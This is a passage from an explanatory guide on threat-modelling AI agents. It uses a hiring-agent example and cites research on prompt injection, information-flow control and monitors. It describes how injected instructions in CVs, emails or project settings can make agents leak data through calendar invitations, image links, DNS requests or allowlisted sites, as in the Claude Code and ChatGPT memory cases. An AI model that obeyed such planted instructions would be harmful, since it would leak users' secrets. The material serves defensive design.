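The map should show where each **credential** is stored and whose authority it carries. If the hiring agent uses one company-wide account to read the shared drive, the drive cannot link a request to a particular recruiter's task. If the account's password is in a file the agent can open, the password can enter the agent's context and leave through any outbound edge.

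A **message between agents** should get no more trust than the least trusted thing its sender has read. Suppose the company adds a screening agent that summarises CVs for the hiring agent. The summary comes from inside the company, but an applicant can influence its content.

**Outbound traffic** includes anything that passes information to another machine, even if no one thinks of it as sending. A link, an image that loads automatically and a line in a supplier's log all count. **Human approvals** also have an outbound part, because the person decides based on the description the system shows them. The map should record who writes that description, which actions require approval and how the system enforces that requirement.

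**Releases** can come from people other than the developers. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report flaws they found in the coding agent Claude Code. When a user downloaded and opened a project, its settings files could make the agent run commands and leak the user's access keys. A team might well have classed those settings as configuration and assumed that only its own staff could change them.

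### What to ask at each edge

Zhang and colleagues asked three questions at each trust boundary in OpenClaw: what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. A team can answer these questions for every edge, along with Beyer's questions about a compromised source and the identity the sender asserts.

1. What crosses here, and who could have written or altered it?
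2. What can happen as a result?
3. Which component checks it, and can anything get past that component?
4. How does the receiving side know who sent it?
5. What happens if the sender is already compromised?

One edge carries the hiring agent's calendar invitations to candidates. The model writes the text in the description field after reading the CV and the interviewers' notes, so the candidate may have influenced it. The calendar service then emails that text to the candidate in a genuine invitation from the company's account. Nothing checks the text, because the recruiter approves only emails that the agent sends directly. If an instruction in the CV has taken control of the model, the interviewers' notes go out in the invitation.

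The fifth question keeps a team from labelling an edge "internal" and examining it no further. The company trusts the interviewers who write the notes, but an attacker who took over one interviewer's account could put instructions in those notes. The team assumes that one sender at a time is compromised and records which invariants would still hold. It doesn't have to assume that everyone is compromised at once, which would make any system look hopeless.

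Many of the answers will concern ordinary software faults. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw from three and a half months of 2026. The most common class, with 77 flaws, was authorisation bypass, in which the software lets someone do something they aren't allowed to do. These figures come from a single product that many people were examining, so they can't establish the rate for agents in general, but they are still a good reason to answer the third question by reading the code. The researchers also wrote rules for automatic code scanners. These rules pointed to the right file for up to 75% of the flaws in a held-out set, but only 6 of 50 sampled warnings on the current version of OpenClaw were real.

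### Checking the map by layer and by time

A team that works outward from the context will miss anything it doesn't think to trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) offers a second way to map the system, the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM). Like MAESTRO, LASM has seven layers, but it pairs each layer with an assumption that an attacker could exploit. The last column of the table rephrases each assumption as a question for the hiring company.

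| Layer | Assumption | Question for the hiring company |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model is sound | Who trained the model, and who can replace it? |
| Cognitive | The model's own reasoning is correct | Can a false claim in a CV change the agent's later steps? |
| Memory | Retrieved text is reliable | Does anything a candidate wrote remain for later tasks? |
| Tool execution | Tool results are facts | Who can write text that the calendar tool returns? |
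| Coordination | Other agents deserve the trust their role gives them | Does any other agent send this one messages? |
| Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models are harmless | Who can update the calendar tool? |
| Governance | Logs faithfully reflect what the agent intended | Can anyone trace an invitation to the text behind it? |

Chu also sorts attacks by the delay between planting something and the harm it does. The harm can come in the same model call, later in the same session, or in a future session through memory. A fourth class covers attacks whose delay isn't tied to sessions, such as gradual drift in the agent's behaviour or a hidden trigger trained into the model.

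Seven layers and four kinds of delay make a grid of 28 cells. The team places its edges in the grid and asks, for each empty cell, whether such an attack is impossible in this system or nobody has looked for one. The hiring company's agent keeps no memory between applications, so the company would leave the cell for memory and future sessions empty. Without questioning that empty cell, the company might not notice that the calendar works as an unintended memory, since a candidate can type a message into it today that the agent reads next week.

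Chu used the grid to sort 116 research papers. Only 9 of the 144 placements fell where the top three layers meet the two slowest kinds of attack, and seven cells had no published defence. The placements therefore show where researchers have looked, but provide little evidence of where attackers strike. One person did all the sorting, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed.

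The paper also presents as a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. This follows almost directly from the theorem's assumptions that the control reads only its own layer's data and that the attack appears only in the other layer's. But real attacks tend to cross layers. The hiring leak came in through a document and went out through the calendar, so the company could have stopped it at either point.

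### Eleven attacks and the edges they used

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real agent products and records which established security principles each one violated. The principles are mainly useful for choosing controls, but the tally also helps map the system. An attack can count in several rows.

| Weakness | Attacks out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data or instructions flowed where they should not have | 11 |
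| The agent had more privilege than its task needed | 6 |
| Some actions or inputs escaped a full check | 3 |
| The agent could alter something that should have been protected from it | 2 |
| The design relied on a person who could be fooled | 2 |

The counts are approximate. For example, the paper's text gives excess privilege as another cause of the attack on ChatGPT's memory, which would bring that count to seven.

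Two edges in that attack lacked an adequate control. One led from untrusted content into memory, and the other carried the user's conversations out of the Mac app in an image address. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that OpenAI had added a check on image addresses in December 2023, but only to the web version. New Mac and Android apps shipped without it, and a map that showed "ChatGPT" as one box would have missed that gap. OpenAI closed the outbound edge in September 2024, but a website could still write to memory when the post appeared.

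In the Claude Code case, the missing control was on an easily overlooked outbound edge, the DNS requests that turn a domain name into a network address. The agent normally asked the developer before running a command, but a list of supposedly safe commands needed no approval, and some of them triggered DNS requests. These requests can carry data to whoever runs the domain, so an injected instruction could use them to send out the developer's secrets. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an official record of the flaw, attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist". According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic fixed it in June 2025, 11 days after receiving the report.

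The paper sorts the attacks by principle, but its descriptions also let us sort them roughly by edge. Four, including the one on ChatGPT's memory, left the system through text that other software displayed or ran, such as a link, an image or a code that controls a terminal window. Three used commands or tools with network access. In two, the agent wrote to its own memory or settings, and in another two it carried text from one application to another, much as a person would by copying and pasting. The last one reached files on the developer's computer that were unrelated to the task. Teams could easily leave the screen, the clipboard or the settings file off their map, though few would forget the email tool.

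The authors chose these cases, and ten of the eleven come from Embrace The Red, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. Without a base rate, readers can't tell from the cases how often agents suffer such attacks or which edge fails most often. The score of eleven out of eleven is also partly due to a broad definition of an insecure flow. In one case, the paper counts the agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as an insecure flow, but this happens in nearly every prompt injection.

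### How maps go wrong

Teams often leave shared services off their maps because another team owns them, or because everyone uses them and nobody thinks of them as part of the agent. A shared service can undermine the isolation between the agents that use it, as happened in the 2026 incident at OpenAI. Each shared service needs its own box, with arrows to and from everything that uses it. The team can then ask whether one user can leave something in the service for another, and whether the service can reach places its users can't.

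Indirect routes to the network are harder to see because each part may be approved. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* describes a later flaw in Claude Code, which allowed web requests to any page on huggingface.co. Anyone can publish files on that site, so an attacker could direct the agent to their own files and use the requests as a hidden channel for stolen data. The arrow on the map should have continued past Hugging Face to everyone who can publish there and see the requests for their files.

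Maps also go out of date when someone adds a tool. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes software that graphs how data could pass from one tool to another, such as from reading an email to sending one. The number of possible routes grows faster than the number of tools. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so adding one more creates 2*n* new pairs. The hiring agent has four tools, for CVs, notes, email and the calendar, which makes 12 pairs, and a fifth tool would add eight. AgentRaft uses code analysis and a language model to discard the many pairs that carry nothing of interest. The payment study that tested MAESTRO likewise found threats that depended on how a company connected the parts.

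Suppose the company gives the hiring agent a web search tool so that it can check candidates' qualifications. The map needs an arrow in each direction, though most people would draw only the incoming one. The agent sends out search terms, and after reading the notes it might search for a phrase from them. The search company would then receive confidential text, and so would any website if the agent opened an address containing that text. Among the incoming results, a page that a candidate controls can influence the agent's next email, invitation and search.

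## Deciding which edges need controls first

The hiring company can't put a control on every edge at once. Some attacks succeed by going through parts of its system that each pass inspection, so inspecting the parts one at a time and starting with the weakest can miss these attacks.

### When every part passes

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a STRIDE review of an office assistant. The mailbox requires a login, the document search filters what it retrieves, access controls protect the model and its instructions, and the tools come from an approved list with permission checks. The reviewer passes all four components.

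An attack like EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft's Copilot, would still get through. An email containing hidden instructions arrives, the search retrieves it, the instructions change the model's plan, and permitted tools gather private data and send it out. Each component performs its usual function, so a reviewer who checks one component at a time would find no problem.

Schneider invented this review to make his point, and a more careful reviewer might have questioned the document search. He argues that the same six STRIDE threat types would expose the attack if the reviewer applied them to the whole path.

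### Tracing paths and finding a cut

The team can find such paths by working through its invariants one at a time.

1. It marks every edge that brings in untrusted input, and every edge where an action or disclosure could break the invariant.
2. It writes down each route that connects the two through the model, along with any other edge the breach needs, such as the one that supplies private data.
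3. It looks for the smallest set of edges that includes at least one from every route. Such a set is a cut. If the controls on its edges work, no route is left.

To decide which edges need controls first, the team should assume that anything in the context can influence any later tool call. Invariant Labs (2025) points out that an agent may use any combination of its tools while it runs. This assumption makes the work manageable because the team only has to list what can enter the context and what can leave it.

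The diagram shows part of the hiring agent, with its edges numbered.

```
CVs ------------------- 1 -->  +-------+  -- 4 -->  emails to the candidate
Calendar messages ----- 2 -->  | agent |
Interviewers' notes --- 3 -->  +-------+  -- 5 -->  invitations to the candidate
```

A candidate could break the invariant "Nothing a candidate receives contains interviewers' notes" by planting an instruction through edge 1 or 2. The notes come in through edge 3 and the text goes out through edge 4 or 5, so there are four attack routes: 1-3-4, 1-3-5, 2-3-4 and 2-3-5. The invariant also covers accidents, in which the model includes the notes without any instruction from a candidate, so routes 3-4 and 3-5 count too.

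| Edges with a working control | Attack routes left | Accidental routes left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1-3-5 and 2-3-5 | 3-5 |
| 1 and 2 | None | 3-4 and 3-5 |
| 3 | None | None |
| 4 and 5 | None | None |

The first row shows the company's current setup, in which a recruiter approves every email. The smallest cut is edge 3 alone. To control it, the company could withhold the notes from the agent and have a recruiter choose each interviewer.

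A second invariant changes which edges need controls. Suppose the company adds "A candidate receives a job offer only after the recruiter has approved it." A hidden instruction in a CV could make the agent send a false offer without reading any notes, so controlling edge 3 would not help. The model could also send one by mistake. The smallest cut that protects both invariants from attacks and accidents is edges 4 and 5. A team should therefore compare cuts across all its serious invariants before implementing one.

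*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats the choice of which edges to control as a hitting-set problem, in which the goal is to block every dangerous chain with the least burden on users. A team with five edges can check all 32 possible sets by hand, but 30 edges give more than a billion. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every large case. The team may also be unable to list every chain in advance. In practice, it can look first for an edge that many chains share.

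*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) looks for shared points of this kind in a much larger system, a fleet of agents carrying a hidden destructive instruction. An attacker could build the instruction into software that every agent installs, plant it later in shared memory, or have infected agents pass it to others. Scanning new software would close only the first route. A permission check outside the agents would close all three, because each ends with an agent using its authority to destroy something. Matsuoka found no public report of a complete attack like this, so the analysis shows where controls would work but not how likely such an attack is.

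### Software that looks for paths

Invariant Labs offers software for tracing paths, using a technique it calls toxic flow analysis. The software graphs the possible sequences of tool calls, labels each tool by how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, and then flags dangerous sequences. Invariant Labs released the software as a preview with no figures on missed or false warnings, and Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes the technique as still in its early stages.

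In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further with software that computes a cut before each tool call. It traces how untrusted or protected data could have influenced the proposed call. Each edge has a weight, and the software picks the cut with the lowest total weight. Edges it can't control have infinite weight, as do past events, since it can't change a call that has already run. If it has no safe way to cut off a suspect argument, it can block the whole call.

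In tests on 1,167 paired cases, however, most of the security gain came from a different part of the system, which compares a call's effects with what the user authorised. A path shows that untrusted text could have influenced a call, but not whether the user wanted the call anyway. A team can therefore use a cut to decide where to put a control, but still has to decide what that control should check.

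### The lethal trifecta

Two short rules from 2025 approximate this analysis for teams that can't trace every route. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

If an agent can read content an attacker can write, access private data, and send data out, the attacker can put an instruction in the content and have the agent send him the private data. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues, access private code, and open pull requests that exposed what it had read.

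In the diagram, edges 1 and 2 bring in untrusted content, edge 3 brings in private data, and edges 4 and 5 lead out. Removing any one of these three capabilities cuts all four attack routes. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the way out. People who combine tools from different suppliers can't rely on this, because no vendor controls the whole combination. The way out can also be hard to find; several of the eleven product attacks in the previous section used a link or an image.

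The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison later acknowledged. The false job offer involves no private data, so a company could remove edge 3, pass the trifecta test and still send a false offer. The rule also doesn't address accidents, because the model can put notes in an invitation without reading any untrusted content.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third capability to include actions. It also draws on an older rule for the Chromium browser. As Willison (2025) explains in *Chromium Docs*, browser code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

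- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

Meta shows three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without private data, which removes B. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it might browse the web first and then open internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate at that point and doesn't get it back.

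Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Meta security researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only on systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

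Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Without the notes, the hiring agent has B only if the company's email account counts as a sensitive system. It should, because a false offer from that account could do real harm, but a team that thinks of B as "private data" would get this wrong. To decide what is sensitive, the team needs the invariants that the short rule seemed to make unnecessary.

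Meta lists harms that the rule does not cover, including agents' mistakes, excessive privileges and wrong information in an answer. An internal coding agent with B and C but no untrusted input could satisfy the rule and still delete a live database. Meta also says that people may approve an action without reading the warning.

Neither rule comes with a measurement of how many attacks it prevents, but both are useful as quick checks. Schneider uses the trifecta this way after tracing the attack paths. He checks whether any type of session combines all three capabilities and, if so, removes one of them.

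### Impact first, then likelihood

A team with dozens of open routes has to decide which to close first. Risk managers have traditionally ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this stops working for very large systems, and recommends using impact to set the priority and likelihood to guide the response.

At three billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 3,000 times a day. Multiplying impact by likelihood hides this. A serious leak with an impact of 10 and a likelihood of one in a million scores 0.00001, while a clumsy email with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of one in a thousand scores 0.001, which ranks it a hundred times higher than the leak.

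The ten-point scale causes much of that bad result. The leak might cost ten thousand times as much as the clumsy email, but the scale can rate it at most ten times worse. A larger number of users does not explain the result on its own, because it makes both failures more common in the same proportion. A team with realistic cost figures could still sensibly multiply likelihood by impact, but few teams have such figures for a new agent, so it is safer to start with impact.

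If the hiring agent handled only 200 interactions a day, a one-in-a-million accident would occur about once in 14 years. This low volume wouldn't make attacks rare, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it every day.

The likelihood of a failure still affects how to respond to it. Microsoft suggests that people can handle rare but severe failures through escalation and review, while frequent failures need automatic controls. Every threat needs a response plan, however unlikely it seems.

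Impact alone can't put a long list of severe risks in order. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) scored 15 groups of attacks on a model of a hospital assistant, and all 15 had the same impact score. Adding a score for how easy each attack was barely helped, since 13 still tied at 7.5 out of 10.

This is partly because they scored each attacker goal as having one kind of high impact and assumed that the system had no defences yet. A hospital could break some of the ties by ranking its own losses, since it would probably consider altered treatment worse than a short delay in opening records. But a team that has already limited its list to severe risks will run into the same problem. A detailed scoring guide can help raters agree, as the payment study found, but it doesn't help when the threats deserve the same score.

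### Attack trees and the healthcare study

Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore relied more on attack-defence trees than on the totals. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into steps. The attacker needs to complete only one of the steps below an OR node, all of the steps below an AND node, and all of the steps in a particular order below a sequential AND node. An attack-defence tree also shows the controls that make each step harder.

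The hiring agent's leak fits into a small tree. A candidate reads the notes if an instruction enters by edge 1 or 2, the notes enter by edge 3, and the text leaves by edge 4 or 5.

The hospital assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. The researchers drew one attack tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to them. Most attacks start with preconditions that give the attacker a foothold, followed by an execution step that uses it.

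Each step gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors measure how close the attacker must get (*AV*), how complex the attack is (*AC*), what privileges it requires (*PR*) and whether a user has to take part (*UI*). Easier attacks get higher numbers. Most of the values come from published flaws that resembled each step. An OR node gets the highest score among its options, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. An AND node gets the lowest score among its steps, because the hardest step limits the attack. Impact is added only at the goal, so that the consequences of a step shared by several attacks aren't counted more than once.

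For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, the tree includes five ways an attacker could gain a foothold: taking over a user's account (2.84), infecting a user's machine (3.89), misusing their own account (2.84), stealing an access key (2.07) or intercepting the connection (2.22). The highest of these scores is 3.89, and injecting the prompt also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding 3.60 for impact and rounding up gives 7.5.

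The researchers then recalculated the score with different sets of defences. They ranked the cost of each control from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

| Defences | Gaining a foothold | Injecting the prompt | Whole path | Score with impact | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' machines | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
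| Clean and separate the input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting users' machines helps only a little, because the attacker can take over an account instead. Protecting all five footholds works much better in this model. It also lowers the injection score, because the researchers assume that an attacker with a less reliable foothold will find the next step harder.

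Human approval adds cost without improving the final score, because the score depends only on the hardest step. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this a strength, since it helps teams avoid duplicating protection. But if two independent controls each stopped nine attacks in ten, together they would let through only one in a hundred, and the method would give no credit for the second control. A low score for an extra control is therefore a reason to question it, but not enough reason to remove it.

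Another problem is that the tree requires one of the five footholds even when the malicious text comes from a poisoned knowledge base, which an attacker may be able to poison without touching any user's account, machine or connection. If that attack had its own route, protecting the five footholds would leave its score at 3.89, while cleaning the input would reduce it to 2.22, so the cheaper defence would come out ahead. The calculation can't correct for a missing route, so a team should check its tree against its map before comparing scores.

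The scores also depend on the researchers' estimates of how much each control helps, which they did not test on a working system. The trees are most useful for finding steps that several attacks share. For instance, account takeover can lead to altered treatment and leaked records, so a stronger login would protect against both.

### Choosing between cuts that work

When several cuts would work, or several severe risks tie, a team should first ask which edges it can control. Matsuoka points out that some cuts are easier to enforce than others. Software outside the model can reliably refuse an action, but finding a hidden malicious rule requires judging what text means. The hiring company has this difficulty with edges 1 and 2, because it must accept CVs from strangers and would have to filter them.

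Filters have a poor record against persistent attackers. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They kept adjusting their attacks and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human attackers in a 500-person contest beat all 12. Models have become more resistant since then, but an attacker can still cross an edge if its filter fails after enough attempts.

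Of the edges it can control, a team should start with those that lead to irreversible harm. The hiring company can undo a mistaken interview booking but not a leak of the notes. It should also prefer edges where controls protect several invariants. Controls on edges 4 and 5 can prevent both leaked notes and false offers, while a control on edge 3 prevents only the leak.

Controls can also make an agent less useful. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a defence that cuts each type of route where this will disrupt users least. It blocks writes of untrusted text to high-authority configuration files. An agent can still save untrusted text in ordinary files, but the defence keeps those files away from models with powerful tools. When an agent has to read outside content, the defence allows the read and then restricts the agent's high-risk actions.

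If the hiring company closed edge 3, a recruiter would have to choose every interviewer. If it used a fixed template for invitations, candidates would lose little more than a personal sentence or two. Since a recruiter already approves the emails on edge 4, the company should start with the invitations on edge 5. If the calendar service didn't allow a fixed template, the company could stop the agent from sending invitations. Microsoft likewise advises teams to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, rather than accept the risk by default.

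## Choosing controls and placing them on the edges

The hiring company has decided to start with calendar invitations and must now choose how to keep interviewers' notes out of them. It could instruct the model never to include the notes, add a detector that scans each invitation, or have ordinary software fill in a fixed template. The instruction works only if the model follows it, and the detector works only if it recognises the notes even when the model has reworded them. The template works even if hidden text from a candidate has taken control of the model.

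### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for controls like the template. It says builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce invariants in the system around it. Operating systems already treat programs this way, checking each request to open a file without first deciding whether the program is malicious. A well-behaved model will make fewer forbidden requests, but the system should refuse them whatever their cause.

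A reference monitor sits outside the model, checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs, and refuses any that violate the policy. When the hiring agent tries to send an invitation, the monitor can compare the text with the template and refuse the request if they differ.

The monitor helps only if no action can bypass it, a requirement known as complete mediation. If the company later gave the agent a command-line shell that could contact the calendar service directly, the agent could send an invitation without any check.

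Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. The hiring agent has to create interviews, but its calendar account shouldn't be able to read the directors' diaries. The Claude Code leak through DNS requests was possible partly because the agent could run the network command `ping` with any arguments, which few coding tasks need.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. It includes the operating system, the sandbox, the monitor and the policy itself, but not the model or most tools. For the hiring company, it also includes the template, because an agent that could edit the template could put the notes there. Builders should keep the TCB small, because the model may attack it and extra code can add flaws. The paper also argues against using a second language model as the monitor, because nobody can specify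 exactly what it will refuse, and an attacker can try to fool it too.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that if a monitor checks every effect before it happens and works correctly, everything the agent actually does complies with the policy, even if the model is malicious. In the paper's example, an agent tests a client's website for flaws. It may send only two types of web request, only to the client's domain, and no more than 10,000 in total. When a page on the site contains instructions to send the agent's findings to another domain, the monitor blocks the request because that domain is out of scope.

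The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the policy, effects that bypass the monitor, or information concealed in the content or timing of permitted messages. For example, a monitor that checked only the recipient's address would let the hiring agent send the notes to the candidate, because the candidate is the correct recipient of the invitation.

A monitor must therefore be placed where it can observe whatever the rule mentions. David and colleagues point out that a check inside the operating system can detect the destination of an encrypted web request but not its type. Similarly, a network filter could detect that the hiring agent had contacted the calendar service but couldn't read the description field. The company should put its check in the calendar tool, before the request leaves.

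### Credentials, sandboxes and outbound limits

A scoped credential works only for certain data and actions, and often only for a limited time. The company could issue one for each application, so that it opens only that candidate's file and expires when the task ends. If an instruction led the agent to request a rival's details, the shared drive would reject the request. The company would have to build a system to issue these credentials. It would also have to predict what access each task needs, because a task will stop halfway if its credential is too narrow. Scoped credentials also can't stop the original leak, since the agent needs this candidate's notes to choose the next interviewer.

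A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to the agent's code. It is most valuable for agents that run commands, but it takes time to set up, and some tasks fail because the agent needs something outside the sandbox. The hiring agent has no shell, so it would gain little from one.

Deployments usually limit outbound traffic with a proxy that allows connections only to listed destinations. Data can still leave through any listed destination, as Claude Code's access to Hugging Face showed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. The hiring agent has to write to candidates, so blocking email would defeat its purpose.

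### Information-flow control

Access controls decide whether the agent may read the notes, but information-flow control also restricts where they can go afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how Microsoft researchers applied it to agents. Software attaches labels to each piece of data, recording who may read it and whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result:

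readers(*x* and *y* combined) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the recruiter and the interviewers may read both the notes and the candidate's CV, but the candidate may read only the CV. Text derived from both documents may go only to the recruiter and the interviewers, so the monitor blocks any invitation to the candidate that contains it. The label for outside influence marks the derived text as untrusted if an outsider could have written either document.

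These labels support two rules. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent can send data only to people who may read it. Under the integrity rule, the agent can take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The company needs both rules because a false job offer contains nothing confidential and would pass the first.

Tracking is difficult because the model mixes everything in its context. The tracking software has to assume that each word of output depends on every input, as it would for the calendar agent. Researchers call this label explosion or label creep, and it can leave an agent unable to do much.

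A better arrangement of agents reduces label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks across different networks of agents and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Splitting the work among more agents lowered that share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but even the ideal layout for each task left some label creep. Adding agents can also create many more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. The simulation used no language model, so it measures how labels spread, not how many real tasks would fail.

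Other software estimates which inputs actually affected an output. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, the method removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept their labels. This is useful progress, but a company that adopts the method gives up a guarantee, because the labels then depend on an estimate.

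The remaining option is a controlled exception. Declassification releases specified confidential data, such as the interview time, and endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. Someone has to authorise each exception carefully, because an attacker will look for one that is too broad. Some controls also slow the agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that running the model several times or tracking every variable adds too much delay for some agents.

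### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Labels spread less if the model that chooses the actions never reads the untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once it has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

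| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Lead it to pick the wrong listed action, if the injection is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
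| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Make an extracted value wrong |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has turned it into a query | Influence that query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce or the dual LLM pattern for an assistant that screens CVs. With map-reduce, a dishonest applicant could inflate his own rating but couldn't affect anyone else's. All six patterns deliberately give up some flexibility. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

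CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds tracking to the dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model with no tools extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
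4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the values and their records, then allows or denies the call.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo and performed tasks about as well as other agents.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally works out limits of this separation. In a dual LLM design, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends it. CaMeL's records can catch this because they travel with the text, but they can miss a leak through the plan's choices. If the hiring agent sends one template when the notes are favourable and another when they are not, the candidate can learn which they were from the template, even though it contains none of their text.

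In this case the company wants the candidate to know. Costa and colleagues accept the same gap in their system, because closing it would block nearly every outward action after the agent has read something private.

When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, the FIDES system stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also limit the form of the answer. For example, if a candidate declines an interview slot, the quarantined model might have to return "reschedule", "withdraw" or "other". The candidate can still mislead the quarantined model into choosing the wrong word, but she can't use its answer to pass an instruction to the planner.

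Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo in May 2025. The table shows how many injections succeeded and what share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
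| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks were essential, since FIDES without them still let 21 attacks through. But they also reduced task completion. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with checks completed 50%, which was still eight points better than the ordinary agent with the same checks. Many of the failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids.

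The zeros may be too optimistic. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to choose its labels before it knows the attacks. They also left out cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, including attacks that only altered text. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks. The completion figures are probably too low for current models. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time, completion in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%, because o1 handled the variables better.

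### Human approval

A person can judge things that no rule covers, such as whether a rejection email is needlessly harsh, but people get tired. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that an attacker can word a request to deceive the reviewer. Neither group measured how quickly attention declines.

If the recruiter has to approve all 200 emails the hiring agent sends each day, and each takes her half a minute, she spends 100 minutes a day on messages that are nearly all fine. She will probably start to skim. The company would do better to use templates for routine messages and have her approve only job offers, which are rare and hard to take back.

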